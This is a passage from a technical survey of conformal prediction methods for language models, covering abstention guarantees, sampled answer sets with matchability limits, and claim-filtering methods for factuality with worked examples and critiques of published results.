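Xu and colleagues instead let the user choose how often the system answers. They set the cutoff at a quantile of the uncertainty scores of all calibration questions, whether the system answered them correctly or not. The probability of answering a new question is then at least $1-\alpha$ and, if the scores have no ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Here $\alpha$ is the abstention rate, which is not directly related to errors.

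They then derive a lower bound on the conditional share of right answers:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{m}{n}.$$

The model is right on $m$ of the $n$ calibration questions, and $1-\beta$ is roughly the share of those right answers that fall below the cutoff. The derivation uses Bayes' rule, but it treats $m/n$ as the model's true accuracy, when it is only an estimate. It also takes $\beta$ from the calibration data, whereas the conformal guarantee requires the level to be fixed in advance.

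The bound gives little protection. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$, the model is right on 600 questions, and the system answers 501 of them, 420 correctly. The formula gives a lower bound of 83.7%, just below the observed share of correct answers, 83.8%. The sampling error of that share is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share will often fall below the bound. A conventional 95% lower limit would be about 81%.

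The uncertainty score in this method comes from the model's internal vectors. It measures how much the model's MLP blocks, which Xu and colleagues regard as its store of facts, contribute to the answer and change its direction. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers turns these measurements into a confidence score. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 and was higher than that of every competing score on each dataset. On average, 75.0% of the answers given were right. The method needs access to the model's internals. Xu and colleagues also used 80% of the labelled questions to construct the score, leaving 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

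The three abstention methods differ in the probability that they bound, so their $\alpha$ values are not comparable:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ACSE | Share of right answers accepted | 92.3% accepted at $\alpha = 0.1$; 8.8% of answers wrong, but the figures are inconsistent |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 7.1% on TriviaQA at $\alpha = 0.1$; about 20% of answers wrong |
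| Xu and colleagues | Share of questions answered, with an approximate bound on the share of answers that are right | 75.0% of answers right on average |

If a model is often wrong, no cutoff can keep its error rate low without abstentions. If it is right on half the questions, a joint error of at most 10% requires abstaining on at least 40% of them, even with a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A conditional error of at most 10% requires abstaining on at least 44%. With an imperfect score, both figures are higher. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower bound on abstention that holds for any distribution of questions.

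## Returning a set of answers that should contain a correct one

A system that is unsure which answer is right can return several instead of abstaining. The guarantee then applies to the whole set, for example that at least one returned answer is correct for at least 90% of questions. Split conformal prediction does not apply directly, because free text has no list of candidates to score. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can still define the set of all texts with a low enough score, but that there is no practical way to list or describe it. Methods for language models therefore build their sets from sampled answers.

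The number of samples needed depends on how often the model is right. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, $k$ samples include a correct one with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A 90% chance of including a correct answer takes seven samples at $p = 0.3$ and 230 at $p = 0.01$, while at $p = 0$ no number is enough.

### Conformal Language Modeling

Quach and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with a method that calibrates when to stop sampling. For each question, the method repeats a short loop, up to 20 times in their experiments:

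1. Sample a new answer.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below $\lambda_2$.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above $\lambda_1$.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence in the whole set is at least $\lambda_3$.

An answer's quality is its probability under the model, adjusted for length, and similarity is word overlap (ROUGE-L). Quach and colleagues compared three measures of confidence in the set: the number of samples taken, the highest quality in the set, and the sum of the qualities.

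The similarity filter removes near-duplicates, but it can also discard a correct answer. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" share three of their four words, an overlap of 0.75. If Sydney comes first and $\lambda_1$ is 0.7, the filter removes Canberra. The guarantee still holds because calibration counts misses in the sets after filtering.

The guarantee has two parameters:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{P}\big(C_\lambda(X)\text{ contains an acceptable answer} \mid \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{cal}}\big) \ge 1-\epsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

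The inner probability is the long-run coverage given one particular calibration set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The outer probability is over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to a long-run coverage of 70% or more. Marginal coverage would only require 70% on average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee requires the questions to be independent.

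The method chooses the three thresholds with Learn then Test, a general calibration procedure from 2021. The user fixes a finite list of settings $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3)$. For each setting, the user counts the calibration questions whose set has no acceptable answer, then applies the binomial test from the previous section to check whether the true miss rate is at most $\epsilon$.

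Testing more settings requires each test to be stricter. With 100 calibration questions, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a setting tested alone passes with up to 22 misses. If the list has 1,000 settings and the 5% is divided equally among them, each passes with at most 12. Quach and colleagues avoid most of this added strictness by using part of the calibration data to find promising settings and testing those in a fixed order on the rest. The guarantee covers all the settings that pass, so the user can pick whichever gives the smallest sets and the fewest unnecessary samples, even on the same data.

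Sometimes no setting passes, and the method returns no sets. For example, if 25 of the 100 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their 20 samples, every setting has at least 25 misses and fails.

The experiments covered TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, news summaries, and chest X-ray reports, where a report was acceptable only if a classifier assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate never exceeded its target. On TriviaQA, stopping based on the highest or the summed quality gave sets less than half as large as stopping after a fixed number of samples, averaged over the targets tested. On the two tasks with longer outputs, stopping after a fixed number of samples gave sets of competitive size.

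### Scores from answer frequency

Quach and colleagues use the model's token probabilities, which some services don't provide. Without them, each answer can be scored by how often it appears among the samples. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) combines this frequency with the answer's agreement with the other samples. *API Is Enough* (Su and colleagues, 2024) refines the frequency with measures such as semantic similarity. Both then set a conformal threshold, as in the Canberra example, where the nonconformity score was one minus an answer's share of the samples.

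*ConU* reports that coverage met the chosen level on seven models and four question sets, even at error rates of 0.05 and 0.01. But Azizi (2026) explains in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* that the method requires a correct answer among the samples for every calibration question and assumes the same for every new question. An error rate of 0.01 is much easier to meet under that assumption than on all the questions a user might ask.

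Suppose instead that 15 of 99 calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, and $\alpha = 0.1$. We can handle these questions in two ways.

- **Leave them out.** The threshold is then the 77th smallest of the remaining 84 scores. Coverage is at least 90% among questions whose samples include a correct answer, but only about 77% among all questions.
- **Give them the worst possible score, 1.** The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, which is now 1. The method returns every sampled answer and covers about 85% of all questions.

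If there were only five such questions, the 90th smallest score would be below 1, so the second approach could exclude some answers and still cover 90% of all questions.

### Coverage cannot exceed matchability

A question is matchable if a correct answer appears among its samples. Let $M = 1$ for matchable questions and 0 for the rest. Since every returned answer is one of the samples,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \le \mathbb{P}(M = 1).$$

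If the sampled answers include a correct one for 60% of questions, no score or threshold for selecting among them can produce sets that contain a correct answer for 90% of questions.

Sampling more answers raises the limit, but most of the gain comes early. When Azizi increased the number of answers per question from 5 to 50 on 26 combinations of model and question set where matchability started below 90%, matchability rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. A larger model helped only moderately. With 50 answers per question, matchability over six question sets was 61% for Qwen3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-32B. On SimpleQA, it was 35% and 37%. These are small open models, and stronger ones should have higher limits on the same questions.

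### CAELUM

Azizi's own method, CAELUM, makes the matchability limit explicit and tries to produce smaller sets by separating two kinds of uncertainty.

1. Ask the model for five clarifications of the question, which reword it or resolve an ambiguity. Sample ten answers to each.
2. Encode the 50 answers with a sentence encoder. Take the first answer as the start of a group, and add every answer whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. Repeat with the first answer that has no group yet, until every answer has one.
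3. Sort the groups from largest to smallest and compute their shares $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_K$.
4. Score the correct group by the total share of the groups before it,

$$s = \sum_{j < k^*} p_j,$$

where $k^*$ is the correct group's position. Unmatchable questions get a score of 1.

If the groups are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9. The grouping depends on the order of the answers and, more seriously, on the encoder. When Azizi switched to e5-large-v2, another contrastive encoder, but kept the 0.7 threshold, the grouping collapsed, and every set contained a single group that the matching rule always accepted as correct.

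CAELUM computes the von Neumann entropy of all 50 answers, $U_{\mathrm{total}}$, and subtracts the average entropy of the ten answers to each clarification, $U_{\mathrm{epi}}$, to get $U_{\mathrm{ale}}$. For example, South Africa has three capitals, one for each branch of government. If the model always names Pretoria when a clarification asks about the executive and Cape Town when it asks about parliament, all the disagreement is between clarifications and counts as aleatoric. Disagreement among answers to the same clarification counts as epistemic. The separation is approximate because a poor clarification can leave the question ambiguous. On questions labeled for ambiguity, $U_{\mathrm{ale}}$ had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63.

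The two uncertainties enter a weight,

$$w(x) = 1 + U_{\mathrm{ale}}(x) + \lambda\, U_{\mathrm{epi}}(x).$$

CAELUM divides each calibration score by the weight before computing the threshold $\hat\tau$. For a new question, it returns each group if the groups before it have a total share of at most $\hat\tau\, w(x)$, so uncertain questions get larger sets. Suppose $\hat\tau = 0.5$, $U_{\mathrm{ale}} = 0.1$ and $U_{\mathrm{epi}} = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the limit is 0.55 and the set contains only Canberra. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $\hat\tau$, the limit is 0.65 and the set also includes Sydney. CAELUM chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest average set on one part of the data and computes the final threshold on another.

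The table shows the results for two models at a target of 90%. Set size is the average number of groups returned.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B: matchable | Coverage | Set size | Ministral-3-8B: matchable | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 | 81.1% | 81.1% | 2.27 |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 1.61 |
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 3.57 |
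| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 2.31 |
| AmbigQA (some questions ambiguous) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.90 |
| AmbigInst (some instructions ambiguous) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 | 88.0% | 85.9% | 2.32 |

When a third model, Gemma-4-E4B, is included, coverage equals matchability in 16 of the 18 combinations and reaches the target in only two. The sets are small because 50 answers usually form few groups. The threshold rarely excludes any group. In a wider test with five models, 97.7% of the sets contained every group when $\lambda$ was 0.

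The epistemic weight therefore has little effect on set size. Over four random splits, the average set size was about 2.21 both with the chosen $\lambda$ and with $\lambda = 0$. In every combination, the difference was smaller than the variation between splits. A version with no weights averaged 2.16, but its smaller average comes entirely from AmbigInst, where the coverage of the two versions may differ. Epistemic uncertainty was slightly more useful for predicting which questions are unmatchable, with an AUROC on average 0.012 higher than that of total uncertainty.

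The additional answers in these sets also contributed little. In a pilot with four models, the most frequent answer was correct for 58.9% of questions, and sets averaging 1.88 groups contained a correct answer for 62.3%. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, found a consistent gap between the accuracy of the model's most likely answer and the share of questions with a correct answer among 20 samples. They sampled at temperature 1.0, while Azizi used 0.5, which probably made Azizi's samples more alike.

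### A guarantee for questions predicted to be matchable

One way to handle unmatchable questions is to predict which ones they are and restrict the guarantee to the rest. Azizi trains a classifier on separate data to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples will include a correct answer. Azizi then sets the threshold using only the calibration questions that the classifier predicts are matchable.

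Let $\hat m(X) = 1$ if the classifier predicts that question $X$ is matchable, and let $\rho$ be the share of these predictions that are wrong. The theorem is

$$1-\alpha-\rho \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \hat m(X) = 1\big) \;\le\; 1-\rho.$$

The upper limit holds because no set can cover the unmatchable questions, the share $\rho$ whose samples include no correct answer. For the lower limit, the standard conformal argument shows that the new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Some questions that meet this condition may be unmatchable, so we subtract their largest possible share, $\rho$.

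With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.15$, coverage is between 0.75 and 0.85, so the method cannot reach the 90% target. If the scores have no weights and the calibration set is large, coverage is about 0.85. About 15% of the calibration scores then equal 1, so the threshold for 90% is also 1 and the method returns every group. Weights can reduce coverage below 0.85 because they also divide the score of 1 that unmatchable questions receive. An unmatchable question with high uncertainty can then have a lower score than a matchable one, and the threshold may be low enough to exclude some correct groups.

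Azizi tested the theorem's setting on five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and six question sets, using four random splits for each combination. The classifier was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question and simple features such as its length and first word. Average coverage was 0.74 among questions predicted to be matchable and 0.65 among all questions. The sets used $\lambda = 0$, so the epistemic weight did not affect these results.

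These averages come from 78 of 120 evaluations. In the others, the training data contained only one class or the classifier's AUROC on the calibration data was below 0.55, so Azizi used the true matchability labels instead. Azizi acknowledges that the theorem does not apply to the 78 evaluations, because they were selected using their calibration labels. The difference of nine percentage points is also between two groups of questions, and the first has more questions that the model can answer. A user still needs a plan for the questions outside that group.

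A separate audit kept all the evaluations and varied how confident the classifier had to be. The last column shows the result of applying the theorem to the average $\rho$.

| Minimum predicted probability | Questions selected | $\rho$ | Coverage allowed at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 0.329 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 0.265 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 0.161 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

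Even when the classifier selects only a fifth of the questions, too many of them are unmatchable for 90% coverage.

### Checking whether the target is feasible

Li and colleagues keep the guarantee for all questions but restrict which error rates the user can ask for. They sample $K$ answers to each of $n$ calibration questions and set $l_i = 1$ if none of the answers to question $i$ is correct. The lowest error rate they consider feasible is

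$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i.$$

If 240 of 2,000 calibration questions have no correct sample, $\alpha_l$ is 0.12, so a target error rate of 10% is infeasible but 15% is allowed.

For a feasible target, the method returns all samples whose confidence score is above a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff by conformal risk control, which the previous section applied to abstention. The cutoff must again satisfy $(W+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $W$ is now the number of calibration questions with no correct answer in their set. According to the theorem, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ whenever $\alpha \ge \alpha_l$.

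Even a set containing all the samples has to satisfy the condition, so $\alpha$ must be at least $\alpha_l + 1/(n+1)$. The $1/(n+1)$ term is negligible with 2,000 calibration questions. A larger problem is that $\alpha_l$ is only an estimate. Conformal risk control requires a fallback that always meets the target. A system that can abstain has one, because it can refuse every question. Here the most cautious option is to return all the samples, and even they may not include a correct answer.

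For example, suppose that 12% of all questions are unmatchable, the target is 10%, and the calibration set has 100 independent questions. In about 23% of such calibration sets, at most nine questions are unmatchable and the method accepts the target. Coverage is then at most 88%, however the method chooses its answer sets. With 2,000 calibration questions, the method accepts the target less than 1% of the time, so the problem is mostly limited to targets very close to the true limit.

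The experiments used 2,000 calibration questions from each of six datasets, including medical and financial ones, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 20 samples per question. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage generally fell short of the target when the allowed error rate was below $\alpha_l$, and met or closely followed the target when the rate was above it. Changing the confidence score, which combined token probabilities, average similarity and group size, affected the size of the sets much more than their coverage. Li and colleagues report set sizes only in charts, which show the sets shrinking as the allowed error rate rises. Merging answers with a similarity above 0.9 shrinks the sets further.

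### Adding "everything else" to the set

Noorani and colleagues remove the limit on coverage by letting a set include, besides sampled answers, a label that stands for all the answers the model has not produced. A set with this label covers any unsampled answer, so the method can reach any coverage target. Because the label gives no information about what the answer is, the method is designed to use it as rarely as possible.

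Whether to add the label depends on the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is not among the samples. Suppose that the model's answers follow the same distribution as the correct ones, with probability $p_y$ for answer $y$. After $t$ samples, the expected missing mass is

$$\theta(t) = \sum_y p_y\,(1-p_y)^t.$$

If a model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that the next sample is an answer not yet seen falls from 0.54 after one sample to 0.32 after two and 0.04 after ten. Each additional sample reduces this chance by less than the one before. Noorani and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of samples, the best policy is to keep sampling each question until one more sample would reduce the chance by less than a threshold that is the same for all questions.

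In practice the probabilities are unknown, so the method uses the Good–Turing estimator, which in its basic form is the share of samples whose answer appears exactly once. If ten samples contain Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once, the estimate is 0.1. If all ten name Sydney, the estimate is 0, although the correct answer is missing. The estimator measures the chance that the model will produce a new answer, and the model may never produce the correct one. The coverage guarantee holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, because calibration on questions with known answers corrects for the error, but a poor estimate makes the method add the label more often.

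The methods in this section guarantee different things:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues | An acceptable answer is in the set for at least $1-\epsilon$ of questions, with probability $1-\delta$ over calibration sets | Independent questions; at least one setting passes the test |
| *ConU* | A correct answer is in the set for at least $1-\alpha$ of matchable questions | Exchangeable questions; every calibration question is matchable |
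| Azizi | A correct answer is in the set for at least $1-\alpha-\rho$ of questions predicted to be matchable | Exchangeable questions; classifier trained on separate data |
| Li and colleagues | A correct answer is in the set for at least $1-\alpha$ of all questions | Exchangeable questions; feasible target |
| Noorani and colleagues | The set contains the correct answer or, if the answer was not sampled, the label "everything else" | Exchangeable questions |

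Noorani and colleagues report that their method produced far fewer uninformative sets than earlier sampling methods on three tasks and two models. Azizi later compared several rules for adding the label on 29 combinations of model and question set, with 50 sampled answers per question. The sampled answers alone covered 65% of questions, compared with a target of 90% with the label included. The sets contained two groups on average.

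| Rule for adding the label | AUROC for unmatchable questions | Sets with the label | Label needed, among sets that have it | Coverage with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi's learned detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.696 | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| Noorani and colleagues' calibration step | n/a | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

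A perfect detector would need to add the label on only about 25% of questions to raise coverage from 65% to 90%. Noorani and colleagues' calibration step added it to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations, but the test left out their sampling policy, so the complete method might do better. The learned detector also had an advantage because its training data could include other models' answers to the same questions. When Azizi excluded all models from the same family, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.751, but the training data still included other families' answers to those questions.

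## Deleting doubtful claims with a threshold that depends on the prompt

Long answers are often partly right. If a biography makes twenty statements and three are false, abstaining discards the seventeen true ones, and returning several biographies leaves the reader to find the errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete the doubtful statements and return the rest. Their method, conformal factuality, uses one threshold for all prompts. Later methods let the threshold vary, because a single threshold allows more errors on some subjects than on others.

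### One threshold for every answer

Mohri and Hashimoto associate each text with the set of all statements that entail it. More statements entail "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" than "Lincoln was born on a farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so the vaguer text has the larger set. A text is correct exactly when its set contains the reference answer. Deleting claims makes a text less specific and its set larger, so conformal prediction can determine how much to delete without listing the set.

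In terms of uncertainty scores, the procedure is as follows. (Mohri and Hashimoto score confidence, which reverses the inequalities.)

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim an uncertainty score.
3. For each calibration answer, find $V$, the lowest score of any false claim. This is the score of the least suspicious false claim. If the answer has no false claims, $V$ is infinite.
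4. Take the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th largest of the $N$ values of $V$ as the threshold $\hat t$. If that rank is larger than $N$, delete everything.
5. In a new answer, keep the claims that score below $\hat t$.

Suppose a model describes Canberra in five claims:

| Claim | Uncertainty score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.05 | Yes |
| It lies inland | 0.15 | Yes |
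| Walter Burley Griffin and Marion Mahony Griffin designed it | 0.30 | Yes |
| Parliament has met there since 1901 | 0.45 | No |
| The High Court of Australia sits there | 0.60 | Yes |

Here $V$ is 0.45, and any threshold up to 0.45 leaves only true claims. Every such threshold also deletes the claim about the High Court, because it scores higher than the false claim.

With 19 calibration answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, the rank is $20 \times 0.8 = 16$, and the 16th largest of 19 values is the 4th smallest. If the four smallest values of $V$ are 0.08, 0.12, 0.19 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.25. The system keeps the first two claims about Canberra and deletes one false claim and two true ones. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold would be the smallest value, 0.08, and only the first claim would remain.

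The ranking argument for split conformal prediction then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every retained claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

An answer fails if even one of twenty retained claims is false, but an empty answer counts as a success. Deleting every claim therefore always meets the target, whereas matchability limits the coverage that answer sets can reach. The guarantee does not set a minimum for how much text remains.

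A language model then rewrites the retained claims as continuous text. The guarantee applies to this text only if the rewriting neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest also showing users the list of claims so that they can check the text against it.

They tested the method on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and marked the claims by hand for 50 biographies, 50 search questions and 50 mathematics problems. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers to the same prompt and had GPT-4 count how many contained it. About a quarter of the original biographies had no false claims. The filter raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For the search questions and the mathematics problems, about three quarters of the original answers were correct. The filter raised this share by some 15 percentage points, deleting about 25% of the claims in the search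 answers and 10% in the mathematics answers.

The average share of error-free answers closely matched the target over 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test answers. The standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring only a stated fraction of the retained claims to be true, but they gained little from this weaker requirement.

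### Why one threshold favours some subjects

This guarantee is marginal, so the error rate can differ between subjects.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on eight subjects, with a target of 80% of filtered answers free of false claims. With Mistral 7B and a single threshold, the rate was 85.6% for inventions but only 73.3% for landmarks. Bringing both to 80% would take a looser threshold for inventions and a stricter one for landmarks. With Gemma 3 12B, the rates ranged from 65.1% for artworks to 87.7% for movies. Both models averaged 80% across the eight subjects.

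Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and grouped them by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold, the error rate varied between the groups, and the filtered biographies were less reliable for people about whom the model had probably seen little text.

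### Exact guarantees for every prompt are impossible

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each prompt separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier result that rules this out for methods that predict a number. If such a method has conditional coverage under every distribution, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that occur with positive probability.

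The calibration set will normally contain no copy of a new prompt. The model may answer similar prompts reliably, but without further assumptions the new prompt could be an exception for which every claim is false. The calibration data would look the same either way, so a rule that is safe for an exception has to be equally cautious when the prompt is not one. A filter for claims would therefore have to delete every claim at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. A help desk that receives the same fifty questions every day could avoid this problem by calibrating each question separately.

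A weaker goal is to guarantee coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the prompts. A single threshold achieves this if its overall error rate is at most $\alpha\delta$, because even if all the errors fall in one subgroup, they affect at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$ of it. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the overall coverage target rises from 80% to 98%. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method that covers all such subgroups can do much better than this crude solution.

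Under the stronger assumption that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes, some methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès with an approximate guarantee for scores that follow a mixture distribution. The alternative to making stronger assumptions is to require coverage only within groups chosen in advance.

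### Guarantees for chosen groups

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, rewrite conditional coverage as a condition on averages. Let $A$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, so that for filtered answers $A = 1$ means that every retained claim is true. Exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,(A-(1-\alpha))\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

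Their method requires this only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition reduces to marginal coverage. If the class contains a function $f$ that is 1 for prompts in a group and 0 for all others, dividing the condition by the group's probability gives coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ in that group. The class can include such functions for several groups, and the groups may overlap. For example, some medical prompts may also be about obscure people. Calibrating each group separately would not work here because a prompt in two groups could have two thresholds.

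The threshold becomes a function $g(x) = \Phi(x)^\top\beta$, where $\Phi(x)$ is a list of features, such as the groups to which the prompt belongs, and $\beta$ holds their weights. Quantile regression chooses the weights by minimising the average pinball loss:

$$\ell(V,g) = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(g-V) & \text{if } g > V,\\ \alpha(V-g) & \text{if } g \le V.\end{cases}$$

A threshold above $V$ lets a false claim through. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss per unit of score is four times as large for such a threshold as for one that is too strict. If $g$ is constant, the loss is smallest when a share $\alpha$ of the values of $V$ lie below $g$, which gives the single threshold again.

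If $g$ is fitted to the calibration answers alone, it fits them better than it fits a new answer, and Gibbs and colleagues show that coverage can then fall well below the target. Their method includes the new answer in the regression, with a hypothetical value for its unknown $V$. The final threshold is the lowest hypothetical $V$ that is at least as high as the threshold the regression gives when that value is included. Including the new answer serves the same purpose as the $+1$ in split conformal prediction.

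For a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of groups and $n$ calibration answers, coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)}.$$

A randomised version achieves coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$. Without randomisation, the upper bound on coverage is looser for smaller groups, so the filter may delete more of their claims than the target requires. In one experiment, Cherian and colleagues used 5,890 calibration biographies in five groups. The least viewed pages made up 1.5% of the data, and their coverage could exceed the target by up to 5.7 percentage points. For the largest group, which made up 39.5%, the limit was 0.2 points.

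Cherian and colleagues adapted this method to claims and found accurate coverage at every level of popularity. The filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. However, these biographies contained so many errors that the researchers counted an answer as acceptable if it had up to three false claims.

They also tried to keep more text by improving the claim scores. Their procedure, conditional boosting, learns a weighted combination of several scores that maximises the number of claims retained after calibration within groups. Adjusting the weights requires the derivative of the threshold with respect to them. This derivative is simple because the fitted function passes exactly through some of the calibration values, which makes the threshold a linear function of those values. On medical questions with a 90% target, boosting raised the share of claims retained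 from 24% to 39%. The comparison was between a single score and a combination of four, so some of the gain may come from having more scores.

Another option is to fix how much text to keep and let the guarantee vary. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer. Their level-adaptive method estimated that it could keep at least 70% of the claims with a 63% guarantee, and it returned almost the whole answer with that probability attached. The method uses separate data to estimate the level, then calibrates so that the stated probabilities are correct on average within each chosen group and range of probabilities, such as medication questions with levels between 60% and 65%. Across the medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85%. A reader who sees 63% knows how likely the answer is to contain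 an error, but not which claims might be wrong.

All these guarantees depend on the chosen class of functions, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the right class is typically unknown.

### Scaling the scores by prompt

Rubashevskii and colleagues learn from the prompts themselves, so they don't have to choose groups. They randomly split the prompts into three parts, using the first two (30% and 40%) for calibration and the third (30%) for testing.

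1. Encode each prompt with a sentence encoder, and reduce its 768 numbers to 32 by PCA. The encoder learned by contrast from pairs of questions and answers, and here it compares prompts, not sampled answers.
2. On the first part, train a small neural network with the pinball loss. From the 32 numbers, it predicts $\hat\tau(x)$, the value that $V$ should exceed with probability $1-\alpha$.
3. On the second part, divide each answer's $V$ by its prediction:

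$$\tilde V_i = \frac{V_i}{\hat\tau(X_i)}.$$

4. Take the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th largest of these $N$ scaled values as $\hat q$.
5. For a new prompt $x$, divide each claim's uncertainty score by $\hat\tau(x)$ and keep the claims whose result is below $\hat q$.

The threshold for prompt $x$ is therefore $\hat q\,\hat\tau(x)$. If $\hat q = 0.9$ and the network predicts 0.4 for the prompt about Canberra, the threshold is 0.36 and three of the five claims remain. If it predicts 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 and only the first claim remains.

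With perfect predictions, $\tilde V$ would exceed 1 with probability $1-\alpha$ for every prompt, so one threshold on the scaled values would give conditional coverage. Real predictions have errors, but recalibration on the second part corrects for them on average.

The proof that marginal coverage survives a poor regressor is short. Once training on the first part is complete, $\hat\tau$ is a fixed function. The method divides every $V$ in the second part, and that of the new answer, by the value of the same function. If the answers were exchangeable before the division, the scaled values are exchangeable after it. The usual ranking argument therefore applies. If there are no ties, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$,

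$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every retained claim is true}) = \frac{k}{N+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof requires $\hat\tau$ to be positive, but not accurate. A network that gives the same prediction for every prompt reproduces the single threshold. A network that outputs random positive numbers still gives the right average error rate, but its thresholds are arbitrarily strict or loose. Training and calibrating on the same answers would invalidate the proof.

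The experiments used 300 prompts in each of eight categories. The next table compares a single threshold, the scaled scores, and two methods that use each prompt's category. One calibrates each category separately, and the other is the boosted method of Cherian and colleagues. "Deviation of the average" is the distance between 80% and each category's mean coverage over 100 random splits, averaged across the eight categories. "Deviation in one split" is a root mean square calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Both are in percentage points.

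| Model | Method | Deviation of the average | Deviation in one split | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Single threshold | 3.60 | 5.5 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | Scaled scores | 0.87 | 5.8 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | Separate calibration | 0.33 | 5.0 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | Boosted | 1.63 | 5.8 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Single threshold | 6.45 | 8.4 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Scaled scores | 0.85 | 5.9 | 82% |
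| Gemma 3 12B | Separate calibration | 0.50 | 4.9 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Boosted | 2.12 | 5.8 | 89% |

Scaling removes most of the systematic differences between categories, even though the method never uses the category labels. With Mistral at a 95% target, scaling also reduced the deviation of the average from 1.87 to 0.59 points. At the 80% target, four encoders gave deviations between 0.52 and 0.84, so the result does not depend on one encoder.

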